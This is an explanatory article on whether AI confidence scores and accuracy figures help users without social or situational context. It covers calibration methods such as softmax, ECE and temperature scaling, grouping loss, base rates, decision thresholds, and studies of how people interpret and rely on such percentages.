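# Social transparency and AI confidence scores: why an accuracy figure alone may not help people understand a prediction

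## The claim that a confidence figure is only a number

Many artificial intelligence (AI) systems that advise people attach a number to the advice, such as "87% confident", which is meant to help users decide how much to rely on it. Many vendors also advertise an overall accuracy for their product. Some researchers in human-computer interaction, the field that studies how people use computers, argue that users need more than a number. They also need background on what the system takes into account, on the case at hand, and on what colleagues did when the system gave them similar advice. Showing users how their colleagues dealt with the advice is called social transparency.

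Ehsan, Liao and colleagues (2021), in *Expanding Explainability*, interviewed 29 people who use, design or build AI systems at work. One, a senior salesperson, described a pricing tool from his own job. It gave him a confidence level and an account of how the AI worked, which he called "gibberish that the engineers will understand". "There is zero context," he said. He could use the tool only because other sellers told him what he needed to know about the prospective customer to produce a worthwhile quote.

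He had two problems, which call for different remedies. He could not understand the number or the technical description, and he lacked facts about the customer, which his colleagues supplied. A clearer explanation of the confidence level would have solved the first problem but not the second. Other people in the study had the second problem even with systems they thought sound. One seller mentioned information that nobody expects a machine to have, such as a client's allegiances or the internal projects that affect its budget. A participant from a security operations centre, which monitors an organisation's network for attacks, said that even with perfect AI, doing nothing is sometimes safest because staff do not know what the machine is missing or what colleagues elsewhere are doing.

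### Accuracy, confidence and explanation

Accuracy is the share of test cases that a system predicted correctly. If a program that looks for fraudulent invoices classified 870 out of 1,000 test invoices correctly, its accuracy was 87%. That figure describes the whole system, so it doesn't change from one invoice to the next. A confidence score estimates the chance that a single prediction is right. The same program may give its prediction for one invoice a score of 99% and its prediction for the next a score of 55%.

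The salesperson spoke of a confidence level, but Ehsan and colleagues introduced his remark with the term "confidence interval", which for a price would normally be a range, such as $90 to $110. Readers of the interview cannot tell which he saw, and he may not have been able to tell either.

Explainable AI (XAI) is the field that tries to make AI systems and their outputs understandable to people. The US defence research agency DARPA popularised the term in a call for research proposals, according to *Conception et évaluation d'interfaces utilisateur explicatives pour systèmes complexes en apprentissage automatique* (Bove, 2023), a doctoral thesis on explanations for non-experts. Much of the field's work explains the model itself, often through feature importance explanations, which list how much each input raised or lowered a prediction. For an insurance premium, such an explanation might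 show how much the driver's age added and how much the make of car took off.

Ehsan and colleagues define an explanation more broadly, as an answer to a why-question. They illustrate this with an imaginary seller at a cloud software company who has to bid for a contract with a large financial institution. The seller reviews the pricing tool's technical explanations, finds them sound, bids on that basis and loses to a competitor. In their account, the seller did not know how other sellers had handled the tool's prices, or about constraints on the client that were missing from the model's data. The example shows what they think technical explanations leave out, but one lost bid is weak evidence, since a well-chosen price will also lose some of the time.

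The breadth of that definition matters a good deal. Suppose the seller asks "why should I go with this price?" and finds a colleague's note that the client has just had its budget cut. The note may settle the question, even though it contains nothing about the algorithm. Someone who thinks that explainable AI should explain the AI will call the note useful information, but not an explanation. The dispute is partly about words, but it affects what designers think they have to build.

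### Where social transparency comes from

In AI, social transparency means showing users how other people dealt with a system's earlier outputs, and in what organisational setting. The version Ehsan and colleagues proposed records who did what with a recommendation, when and why. The idea comes from earlier research on how people work together online.

In *Social Translucence*, Erickson and Kellogg asked which properties of the physical world help people communicate face to face, and how a digital system could offer similar help to large groups working over a network. They proposed making participants and their activities visible to one another, and gave such systems three characteristics: visibility, awareness and accountability. For example, a person who comes late to a meeting can see who is in the room, notices that a colleague is waiting to speak, and knows that everybody saw her arrive.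 She gets very little of this from a shared folder of documents.

Carl Gutwin and Saul Greenberg, who worked on software for teams in different places, set out what team members need to know about each other's work. As Ehsan and colleagues summarise it, the scheme covers who, what and where for present activity, and adds how and when for past activity. It does not include "why", which the AI researchers had to add because a colleague's reason for rejecting a recommendation is the part that most resembles an explanation.

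The term "social transparency" comes from *Social transparency in networked information exchange* (Stuart, Dabbish and colleagues, 2012), which brought observers into the analysis. A person in a network can watch other people's exchanges as well as take part in her own, and she draws conclusions from them, for instance about what the group regards as normal. The framework distinguishes the visibility of people's identities, of the content they produce and of their interactions.

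Ehsan and colleagues applied the term "social transparency" to AI systems. Earlier work had mostly asked how seeing other people's activity affects cooperation with those people. Ehsan and colleagues asked how seeing other people's dealings with an AI system affects a user's view of the system. Stuart and colleagues had theorised about features that were already common in collaboration software, whereas the AI researchers had to propose features first and then ask people what they thought of them.

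### Four things that "helping the user" can mean

Whether a confidence score helps depends on what counts as help. Studies measure at least four outcomes and often blur them.

Understanding is how well a user grasps what the system did. Researchers call this objective understanding when they test it with factual questions. Bove, for example, asked people whether a car's maximum speed affected an insurance premium. Objective understanding can differ from satisfaction with an explanation. *Contextualization and Exploration of Local Feature Importance Explanations to Improve Understanding* (Bove, Aigrain and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment with 80 people in which added background significantly raised satisfaction, but its effect on objective understanding fell just short of significance.

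Trust is an attitude, the belief that the system is dependable, and researchers commonly measure it by asking users. Reliance is behaviour, meaning whether the user follows, adjusts or rejects the advice. Reliance is appropriate when the user follows good advice and rejects bad advice, so more reliance is not necessarily better. Cau and Spano (2025) varied both the explanations and the model's confidence, and found that explanations helped most when predictions were confident and correct. Decision quality is how good the decision turns out to be, regardless of who or what contributed to it.

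In an invented example, a seller prices 100 quotes a month with the help of a tool that gets the price right 70 times and wrong 30 times. To keep the sums simple, the example assumes that she always finds the right price when she overrules a wrong one, and always ends up with a wrong price when she overrules a right one.

| Month | Right prices she follows | Wrong prices she follows | Wrong prices she overrules | Her correct quotes |
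|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: no score | 60 | 10 | 20 | 80 |
| 2: the tool shows "70%" on every quote | 70 | 30 | 0 | 70 |
| 3: a colleague explains what the tool misses | 68 | 4 | 26 | 94 |

In the second month, the score impresses her and she stops overruling the tool. Her trust and reliance increase, but her decisions get worse, even though the score was accurate and 70% of the prices were right. In the third month, a colleague tells her that the tool does not account for customers who have frozen their budgets, which is where most of its errors come from. Her understanding and decisions improve, while her trust falls and she follows the tool 72 times instead of 100. Researchers who measured only trust would count the second month as the success.

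After reading the mock-up's records of what coworkers had done, a security analyst interviewed by Ehsan and colleagues said, "So I am less confident on the AI but more in myself". A designer said much the same. People can feel surer of themselves without deciding better, however, and no real sale tested whether the prices that participants named in the interviews were good.

### "Nothing but a number"

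*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) from a user perspective* (Haque, Islam and Mikalef, 2022) states, in a passage on understandability, that without background and proper contextual information, "the prediction accuracy (confidence measurement) is nothing but a number". The paper is a systematic review of what users need from explanations of AI systems. Haque, Islam and Mikalef searched two large scholarly databases in July 2022 and narrowed 1,707 articles to 58 empirical studies.

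The bracket treats accuracy and confidence as one thing, but users need different background information to understand each figure. A user who sees an accuracy of 87% would want to know which cases the developers tested, while for a confidence score of 87% they would want to know how often predictions with that score come true. The review also uses "accuracy" as one of its four dimensions of a good explanation, where it means how accurate the user perceives the information to be.

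Haque and colleagues cite two studies for the claim, but neither tested it. In one, the interview study, all participants worked through the same mock-up of a sales tool, which justified a recommended price with a feature importance explanation. The study therefore could not compare people who saw only a confidence score with people who saw the score in context. The salesperson's complaint comes closest to the review's wording, but he was talking about a different tool. Ehsan and colleagues ask readers to take their insights as "formative instead of evaluative", since they were developing a concept and had not set out to measure its effects.

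The other study, *Contextualising local explanations for non-expert users* (Bove, Aigrain and colleagues, 2021), was a pilot in which some people saw a plain explanation of a car insurance price and others saw one with added background. Thirteen participants provided usable data, which Bove acknowledges in the thesis is too few for statistical tests. Bove describes both screens without mentioning a confidence score.

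The two studies also mean different things by context. In the insurance work, context is material that designers and experts write in advance about the model, the subject and outside events. In the interview study, it is information that colleagues leave behind as they work. The two can overlap. Both lines of research use the Covid-19 pandemic as an example, and a user could learn of its effect on prices from a designer's note or a colleague's comment. But a company that wants to provide context has to choose between quite different projects, which the review's sentence does not distinguish.

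Taken literally, "nothing but a number" means that a score alone gives the user no useful information. Other passages in the review are hard to reconcile with that. Haque and colleagues report that a tutoring system showed students the confidence value of its decisions and that this helped them accept or ignore a decision. They also write that a high confidence level helps users build trust. They cite the interview study for this too, although the confidence ratings collected there were people's ratings of their own pricing decisions. A score could raise trust without improving understanding, which would be worrying because people would then be following a number they could not interpret. The review's framework would not capture this harm. It links the quality of explanations to effects such as trust and understandability, and those effects to people's intention to adopt and use AI, but it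 leaves out whether people make better decisions.

A more modest reading is that the score is not enough, because good decisions also depend on facts it doesn't include. The experiences of the salesperson and the security staff support this, though their testimony doesn't measure how large the problem is. Testing either reading would take four groups of people working through the same predictions: one with only the score, one with only the background, one with both and one with neither. The background-only group matters because, if it did as well as the group with both, the background would be useful in its own right, and it would be wrong to say it had given the number meaning.

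## What a confidence score measures and what it leaves out

How much background information can add to a confidence score depends on what the score already takes into account. Software can calculate a figure such as 87% in several different ways, and users rarely learn which one their system uses.

### How software produces a score

Many prediction systems are classifiers, which sort each case into one of a fixed set of classes. Imagine one that sorts invoices into genuine, fraudulent and duplicate. For each invoice it computes one raw number per class, known as a logit. A high logit counts in favour of its class, but logits can be negative or far above 1, so they are not probabilities. A formula called the softmax converts them:

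pₖ = exp(zₖ) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ)]

Here zₖ is the logit for class k, n is the number of classes and pₖ is the resulting figure for class k. The exponential makes every figure positive, and dividing by the total makes the figures add up to 1. If the logits are 3 for genuine, 1 for fraudulent and 0 for duplicate, their exponentials are about 20.1, 2.7 and 1, which gives 84%, 11% and 4%. The program predicts "genuine" and shows 84% as its confidence score. This calculation does not include any check of how often such predictions came true.

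An ensemble combines many models, such as 100 decision trees, each trained on a different random sample of past invoices. If 87 trees classify a new invoice as fraudulent, the software can report 87% confidence. That figure measures agreement among the trees. Because all the samples come from the same records, the trees can agree and still be wrong if those records lack something important.

Language models write text in small units called tokens, and a softmax gives a probability for each possible next token. When the answer to a question is a single letter, its probability can serve as the confidence score. Some probability also goes to tokens that aren't possible answers, so Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, divide each letter's probability by the total for all the answer letters. If A has 60% and B, C and D have 20% between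 them, the score for A becomes 60/80, or 75%.

Longer answers are harder to score, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings of tokens with the same meaning. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) put the same question to a model many times, grouped the replies by meaning, and used the largest group's share of the replies as the score. This is again a vote, with one model's repeated answers in place of the trees. The method worked well for base models, which have only learned to predict text, when they answered in a word or a sentence. Scores became unreliable once developers trained the models to follow instructions, or when the models reasoned step by step before answering. Most commercial chatbots have had that training, and many also reason first.

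Users of commercial models often cannot get token probabilities. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) tested 19 language model services in *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, and none returned usable ones. Users can then only ask the model for a percentage. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) objects that this percentage is just more generated text, because the model has learned how people express confidence and not how often they are right when they do. The percentages themselves give this some support. On one task, Michael and colleagues found that 91% of the figures from ordinary chat models were multiples of five, which people also tend to choose. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), small instruction-trained models report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether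 or not they are right.

Stated percentages can contain some information about whether an answer is right. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), researchers asked models how confident they were before and after solving a problem. They measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 in mathematics, AUROC was 0.50 when they asked before the attempt and 0.79 when they asked after it.

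### How researchers check a score against results

A score is calibrated if it matches the results. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the formal condition:

P(prediction is right | score = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1

The vertical bar means "given that". Of 100 predictions scored 80%, about 80 should turn out right. To measure how far a system falls short, researchers sort its predictions into bins by score, compare the average score in each bin with the share that were right, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. The result is the expected calibration error (ECE):

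ECE = Σ (nₘ/n) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

The sum runs over the bins, nₘ is the number of predictions in bin m, and n is the total number of predictions. Suppose a program gives 60 predictions a confidence score of 90% and gets 48 of them right (80%), and gives another 40 a score of 60% and gets 26 right (65%). The gaps are 10 and 5 percentage points, so the ECE is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8 points. The result also depends on the choice of bins. With all 100 predictions in one bin, the average score is 78% and the accuracy is 74%, a gap of only 4 points, because underconfidence in the second group partly cancels overconfidence in the first.

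A low ECE does not show that a score is useful. The pricing tool that showed "70%" on every quote was perfectly calibrated, but its score could not help the seller tell good prices from bad ones. A similar case appears in *TCSAlgBench* (2026), which tested real models on research-level proofs in theoretical computer science. Claude Opus 4.8 had a calibration error of about 2%, far lower than most of its competitors', but the checker accepted only about 2% of its proofs. A model with so few accepted proofs can get an error that low by giving nearly every proof a very low score, even if it cannot pick out the few good ones.

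Developers can often repair poor calibration with little computation. In temperature scaling, they divide every logit by the same number T before applying the softmax, and choose the T that best fits the results on cases set aside for this purpose. With T = 2, the logits 3, 1 and 0 become 1.5, 0.5 and 0, and the score for "genuine" drops from 84% to 63%. The classes stay in the same order, so the predictions and accuracy do not change. Guo and colleagues applied this to an image classifier with 110 layers and cut its ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%. The method relies on future cases resembling the ones set aside. It also adds no information about individual cases, so two invoices with the same logits still get the same score.

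### How well calibrated current language models are

Three studies from 2026 compare the confidence language models stated with how often they were right. Michael and colleagues gave six sets of questions to 11 models, most of them from 2024 and 2025. In one set, which they designed, a model had to guess the age at which a person would die and state the chance that the guess was within a given number of years. Official life tables give the true chance.

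In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list open geometry conjectures that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling, and then had it try. After the researchers removed flawed or already solved problems, 87 remained. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) asked models questions about a folder of invented financial documents.

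| Task | Model | Average stated confidence | Share right | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six question sets | 11 models | 88% | 79% | Michael and colleagues |
| Age at death, within 1 year | 11 models | 34% | 10% | Michael and colleagues |
| Age at death, within 20 years | 11 models | 81% | 92% | Michael and colleagues |
| Open conjectures | ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra | 62% | 10% | Khaitan and colleagues |
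| Financial documents, answers scored 90% or more | GPT-5.6-sol | 98% | 83% | Sánchez |
| Financial documents, answers scored 90% or more | Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 95% | Sánchez |

Like people, models tend to be overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on easy ones. The average gap of nine points in the first row therefore depends on how many hard questions the researchers included.

The conjectures are an extreme case because they were very hard, the model gave its estimates before trying them, and it chose them itself, which favours problems it had scored too high. Its scores were still somewhat useful for ranking. It settled 4 of the 17 problems it had scored at 75% or more (24%), but only 5 of the other 70 (7%). With only nine successes, the size of that difference is uncertain.

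The figures from Sánchez are based on 41 questions, and they probably overstate the overconfidence because an audit found that the automatic grader had marked some correct answers wrong. When the folder also contained irrelevant documents, Fable 5's high-confidence answers were right 89% of the time, against a stated confidence of 94%. The model was less well calibrated on the same questions when it had to search for the evidence.

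Models also differ widely on other tests. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and graded them with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Lower scores are better. Someone who guesses among four options and always states 25% confidence scores 0.1875. The best models scored 0.103 and the worst 0.367, and five of the 15 did worse than the guesser.

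On Scale Labs' leaderboard for *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 very hard questions, the most accurate model gets 55% right with a calibration error of 39 points, while the runner-up gets 47% right with an error of 20. Calibration has improved since the test's operators first published it and reported errors above 80 points, but a buyer who picks the most accurate model may not get the most reliable confidence scores.

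A model whose confidence scores are good on average can still fail completely on one task. Ibrahim and Zaki tested how well Jev, a commercial model built to return probabilities, classified texts for social science. Its median expected calibration error across 15 tasks was 0.157, lower than that of 16 of the 19 language models, though the best of those reached 0.066. On one task, judging empathy in conversations between people seeking and offering support, Jev was right in 38% of the cases it scored at 90% or more, about the rate expected from guessing. Researchers using its scores would have to check them separately for each kind of judgement.

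### Why a high accuracy can go with mostly false alarms

Developers can look for miscalibration and partly correct it. Other problems remain even when every figure on the screen is correct, and the simplest involves overall accuracy.

Suppose a company checks 10,000 invoices, of which 200 are fraudulent. Its program flags 90% of the fraudulent invoices (its sensitivity) and clears 95% of the genuine ones (its specificity).

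| | Fraudulent | Genuine | Share of these predictions that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program raises an alarm | 180 | 490 | 27% |
| Program raises no alarm | 20 | 9,310 | 99.8% |

The program classifies 9,490 invoices correctly, so its accuracy is 94.9%. But only 180 of its 670 alarms, or 27%, are right. An employee who sees "95% accurate" next to an alarm and takes it as the chance of fraud overestimates that chance by a factor of more than three. A program that labeled every invoice genuine would be 98% accurate and never catch a fraud.

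Most of this comes from the base rate, the 2% of invoices that are fraudulent. If 2,000 of the 10,000 invoices were fraudulent, the same sensitivity and specificity would give 1,800 correct alarms and 400 false ones. Accuracy would barely change, at 94%, but 82% of the alarms would be correct. A vendor who tests on data with a lot of fraud can therefore truthfully advertise a figure that gives a customer with little fraud almost no information about how reliable the alarms will be.

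A calibrated confidence score avoids this problem. It would average 27% over the 670 alarms, not 95%, because calibration accounts for the base rate, as long as that rate stays the same.

### Why a calibrated score can still leave out something relevant

Take 100 predictions that a sales tool scores at 80%. Half concern existing clients, and the tool gets 48 of those 50 right. The other half concern new clients, and it gets 32 right. In total 80 of the 100 are right, so the score is perfectly calibrated. Yet a prediction has a 96% chance of being right if the client is an existing one and a 64% chance if the client is new. In symbols:

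P(right | score = 80%) = 0.80

P(right | score = 80%, new client) = 0.64

Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, make the same point with a cancer test. Of the people it scores at 0.6, 60% have cancer, but they could include one group in which everybody has it and another in which only 20% do. The paper splits the error of a set of scores into three parts. Calibration loss comes from scores that do not match the average result. Grouping loss comes from giving the same score to cases whose true chances differ. Irreducible loss comes from randomness that no prediction based on the same inputs could remove.

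The sales example has no calibration loss. Scoring everything at 80% gives a Brier score of 0.16, whereas scoring existing clients at 96% and new ones at 64% would give 0.1344. The difference of 0.0256 is grouping loss. The total grouping loss may be larger, because either type of client could contain further groups with different chances. Researchers never know the true chance for each case in a real system, so they can only put a lower limit on its grouping loss.

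Perez-Lebel and colleagues found this loss in existing image and language models, especially on data that differed from what the models had learned from. In *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (2026), Kobalczyk and van der Schaar looked for regions of similar inputs in which a language model was consistently too confident or not confident enough. They tested 12 base models on four sets of questions. In 18 of the 48 combinations, calibration in the worst region was at least six points poorer than overall, and that region held 41% of the cases on average. Temperature scaling improved calibration overall, but it was less reliable within the regions and often made well-calibrated cases worse. Language can also be the missing context. In *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025), LLaMA3 had an ECE of 4.6% in English and 23.1% on average in other languages.

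Context does not always matter this much. If the tool were right 80% of the time for both types of client, knowing the type would add nothing. A high score also limits how large the hidden differences between groups can be. When a calibrated score is 99%, only 1% of the predictions with that score are wrong, so a group that makes up a tenth of those cases can have an error rate of at most 10%. When the score is 80%, the tool could be wrong about every member of such a group.

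This example may not justify putting more background on the screen, because developers can fix the score if the company records which clients are new. One approach is multicalibration, which *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) defines as calibration within each of a list of groups, including groups that overlap. The tool would then show 96% for existing clients and 64% for new ones, and the seller would need no note about client types. So when the missing fact is already in the database, a better score is an alternative to a better explanation.

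Someone still has to choose the groups. A new client may also be a bank, based abroad and buying at the end of the year, and each of these facts puts the prediction in a different reference class with its own success rate. Narrower classes fit the case better but contain fewer past cases. Even the 64% figure, based on 32 successes out of 50, is compatible with a true rate from about 50% to 76%, and a colleague who remembers three bad prices for foreign banks has far less evidence than that.

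### Whether 85% is high enough

Even a score that took every relevant fact into account would not tell the user what to do, because it does not include the stakes. Let G be what the user gains by acting on advice that turns out right, and L what the user loses by acting on advice that turns out wrong, both compared with not acting. If the advice has a chance p of being right, acting brings on average

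pG − (1 − p)L

which is positive when p is greater than L/(G + L). If a mistake costs four times what a success brings, the threshold is 80%. A score of 85% is then good enough, and acting gains 0.25G on average. If a mistake costs nine times as much, the threshold is 90%, and acting on the same score loses 0.5G on average. Two users can look at the same correct 85% and rightly make opposite decisions.

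The stakes can also be used to calculate what a missing fact is worth. Suppose L is 4G and the tool gives its score of 80% to the existing and new clients from the previous example. A seller who knows only the score is at the threshold and can expect to gain nothing by following the advice. But following it gains an average of 0.8G per existing client and loses an average of 0.8G per new client. A seller who follows the advice only for the 50 existing clients therefore gains 40G in total.

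All of this assumes that users take the number at face value and do the arithmetic, which they often don't. It also assumes that the scores are well calibrated. In an experiment with 252 people, Li, Yang and Lee (2024) found that both inflated and understated scores led to worse decisions (*Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*).

### Facts the model never receives

Developers could add client type to the score. But client allegiances and budget pressures, which a seller mentioned to Ehsan and colleagues, rarely reach the system. A score can reflect their average effect, but not their effect in a particular case.

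Suppose the pricing tool is right 90% of the time when a client's budget is normal and 20% of the time when it is frozen, and one client in seven has a frozen budget. If the tool has no budget data, it is right 80% of the time overall, so 80% is the correct score to show. But a seller who has just heard that this client's budget is frozen should put the chance that the tool is right at 20%.

Sometimes the question makes it obvious that information is missing. ffrench-Constant and colleagues included questions that nobody could answer without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. The models' stated confidence on these was mostly 25%, the figure for a pure guess among four options. But a request for a price does not reveal that the client's budget is frozen. Michael and colleagues call this kind of gap an unknown unknown, meaning relevant knowledge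 that a system lacks without any sign that it is missing.

Conditions can also change after developers have trained and tested a model. If a recession raises the share of frozen budgets from one in seven to one in two, the tool will be right 55% of the time while its screen still shows 80%. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites a large comparison in which both accuracy and calibration got worse as the data became less like the training data. Developers can recalibrate the tool on recent sales so that it correctly shows 55%, but it will show that figure for every client, including those with a 90% chance and those with a 20% chance, until somebody tells the seller or the system which budgets are frozen.

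## How people interpret accuracy and confidence figures

Anyone who reads "80% confident" has to work out 80% of what, compared with what, and according to whom. For a fraud alarm, a full answer might be that 80% of past alarms with this score were right, that only 2% of all invoices are fraudulent, and that the vendor calculated this from last year's records. The screen shows only the 80%, so users have to assume the rest, and their assumptions can be quite different.

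### What the percentage is a percentage of

Weather forecasters have faced the problem of explaining probabilities to the public for longer than AI developers have. For *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow* (2005), Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues asked 750 people in public places in five cities what a 30% chance of rain means. The survey, conducted in autumn 2002, offered three readings: it will rain in 30% of the region tomorrow, it will rain for 30% of the time tomorrow, or it will rain on 30% of days like tomorrow, which is what meteorologists mean.

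Asked what the percentage in a rain forecast refers to, about two thirds of the 103 people in New York chose "days" (the share of days like tomorrow on which it rains), which is the correct reading. About a quarter chose "time" and a few chose "region". In Amsterdam (117 people), Berlin (219), Milan (203) and Athens (108), only a fifth to a third chose "days". "Time" was the most popular answer in all four cities, and "days" was rated the least appropriate. One person in Milan said, "A percentage of days is most absurd." Under the "time" and "region" readings it will certainly rain and only the duration or place is uncertain, whereas under the correct reading it may not rain at all.

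Several people in New York and Berlin thought a 30% chance of rain meant that three out of ten meteorologists expected rain. They misunderstood the forecast, but an ensemble of decision trees does calculate its confidence score from the votes of its trees. Someone who correctly understands one kind of percentage can therefore misinterpret another.

Long exposure to such forecasts helped little. Dutch forecasters had published rain probabilities since 1975 and the Greek mass media published none, yet the "days" interpretation was unpopular in both Amsterdam and Athens. People who had lived with these forecasts for more of their lives were only slightly more likely to choose it (a correlation of 0.2). The Dutch weather institute's website may have added to the confusion by explaining a chance of 30–70% as both "possible" and "in some places".

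The exact share of people who choose each interpretation depends on how researchers word the options. In an American study from 1980, which Gigerenzer and colleagues discuss, only 3% of 79 people chose "time" and 3% chose "area", but 56% mistook the chance of rain at any particular point for the chance of rain somewhere in the area. Begley's *20% chance of rain, 100% chance of innumeracy* reports a later survey of 450 American college students, many of whom took the figure for a share of the area or the time.

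Misreading the forecast also made little difference to what people said they would do. On average, those who chose "days" said they would take an umbrella on an hour's errand if the chance of rain was at least 56%, compared with 54% for "time" and 51% for "region". A user can misunderstand a percentage and still respond to it sensibly, because a higher number means more rain under every reading.

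Some misreadings of rain forecasts, such as taking the percentage as the share of the time it will rain, do not apply to an AI score for an invoice. But a user might misread "fraud, 80%" in other ways, taking it to mean that the program catches 80% of frauds or that 80% of the amount is suspect. The rain survey makes such confusion plausible but does not show how common it is.

### How people weigh accuracy against confidence

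A user who knows what the percentage refers to may still not know whether it is good. Google PAIR's *Explainability + Trust*, part of a guidebook for designers of AI products, notes that novices may not know whether 80% is high or low in a given context. One way to judge the figure is to compare it with how often the user would be right without the system.

Yin, Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, had people predict the outcomes of 40 real speed dates. For each one, they read about a speed dater and that dater's impression of their date, and guessed whether the dater would want to see that person again. They then saw a model's prediction and could change their answer.

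The first experiment had 1,994 people. Some read nothing about the model's accuracy, while others read that it had been 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% on earlier data. All saw the same 40 predictions. In the first half, the stated accuracy accounted for about 6% of the variation in how often people switched to the model's answer after disagreeing with it (an effect size of η² = 0.061). People who read 60% or 70% behaved much like those who read no figure, and only 90% and 95% made a clear difference. A bonus for correct answers had no detectable effect.

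After 20 predictions, people saw their own accuracy so far and the model's, which was 80%. After that, the stated accuracy accounted for only about 1% of the variation in switching (η² = 0.014), although the effect was still statistically significant.

It was reasonable for people to keep giving the stated accuracy some weight. Getting 16 out of 20 predictions right is consistent with a true accuracy anywhere from about 58% to 92%, so people could not tell from the screen whether a model with a stated accuracy of 60% or 90% was that accurate. The stated figures came from tests on 500 speed daters, which are much better evidence as long as the new cases resemble the ones tested.

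Two further experiments varied the accuracy people observed. Among 757 people, a stated accuracy of 90% still led to more switching than one of 60% when the model had got everything right, but the researchers could not detect a difference when it had got only 55% right. In the other experiment, with 1,042 new participants and stated accuracies of 50% and 90%, the stated figure had an effect regardless of the accuracy people had observed. Observed accuracy also affected how often people followed the model, regardless of the stated figure.

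People seem to have compared the model with themselves more than with its advertised accuracy. In the first experiment, agreement with the model rose after the results screen in every group, including those who had been told it was 90% or 95% accurate and had just learned that it got 80% right. Only 68 of the 1,994 participants had done at least as well as the model. Yin and colleagues found this pattern in an exploratory analysis, so it is less certain than their main results. The pattern also had an exception when a model advertised as 90% accurate got only 55% right. People who had done worse than that model did not follow it significantly more afterwards.

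None of these people saw confidence scores for individual predictions. Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, added these scores to the same task and divided 1,224 people into eight groups. The model's scores were between 50% and 80% for half the groups and between 80% and 100% for the other half. Its stated accuracy was 60% or 90%, and its accuracy in the first half of the task was 55% or 95%. The table gives the effects in the second half of the task as Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the spread among individuals. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

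| What was higher | Belief that predictions were right | Agreement with the model | Switching to its answer | Self-reported trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence scores | 0.56 | No clear effect | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Stated accuracy | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.10 (uncertain) |
| Observed accuracy | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

Higher confidence scores made people say that the predictions were more likely to be right, but did not reliably make them follow the model. Rechkemmer and Yin suggest that people treat accuracy as a fact and confidence as the model's own estimate. They also suspect that the effect on belief is partly anchoring. The researchers asked people to estimate the model's chance of being right just after they had read the model's own estimate on the same scale from 0 to 1, so their answers may have shifted towards the number they had just seen.

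The study cannot show that people ignore confidence scores when deciding which predictions to follow. It compared people who saw only high scores with people who saw only lower ones, but a confidence score is meant to help one person tell a 55% case from a 95% case. Some participants also had good reason to discount the scores. If a model reports at least 80% confidence every time but is right 55% of the time, its scores are evidently too high.

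Later work also found that stating a system's accuracy may have no effect. In *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023), 281 people judged ten loan applications with a system's advice. Telling them that the system was 75% accurate did not detectably change how often they followed it. That fits the earlier finding that figures of 60% and 70% had much the same effect as no figure. He et al. suspect that participants overestimated their own skill. Following every recommendation would have given the right answer in seven of the ten cases, but participants' final answers were right only 52% of the time. If that explanation is correct, these users understood the 75% well enough but compared it with an inflated idea of their own ability.

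### How an AI's confidence affects people's confidence in themselves

People's idea of their own ability can also change while they use the system. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, asked 270 people to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year from details such as age, education and occupation. Each participant made 40 predictions alone, 40 with an AI and 40 more alone, and rated their confidence in each answer on a slider. The AI was right 80% of the time, and its average confidence was 80.4%. Participants were right 64% of the time without its help.

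The researchers measured the gap between each person's average self-confidence and the AI's average confidence. This gap narrowed when the AI was introduced (d = −0.42 compared with the first stage) and remained smaller than at the start after the AI was removed (d = −0.30). People rated their own answer to each question before they saw the AI's, so they were not simply copying its score. It made no detectable difference whether the AI advised them, shared the decision with them or made it while they watched.

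Half the participants learned after every question whether they had been right. Their self-confidence also moved towards the AI's while they worked with it, but less than in the group without feedback (d = −0.32 against −0.53). In the last stage, their difference from the starting point was no longer statistically significant, but the other group's remained clear.

Whether moving towards the AI's confidence level does harm depends on where a person starts. During the stage with the AI, 201 of the 270 people were more confident than their accuracy justified but less confident than the AI, so moving towards it made them more overconfident. For example, if someone who is right 64% of the time goes from 72% sure to 78% sure, their overconfidence grows from 8 points to 14. Another 25 people were overconfident and more confident than the AI, so moving towards it reduced their overconfidence. In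 the first stage, more accurate people tended to be slightly more confident (a correlation of 0.17), but the later stages showed no detectable relation between accuracy and confidence.

The evidence that the AI's scores caused the shift in people's confidence is not conclusive. Everyone worked with an AI whose confidence averaged about 80%, and no group made all 120 predictions without an AI. A second group with an AI averaging 60% would have shown whether people move towards the AI's figure or just settle near 80% with practice. Li and colleagues rule out the simpler explanation that working with an AI makes everyone more confident, since some people who started above the AI's level became less confident.

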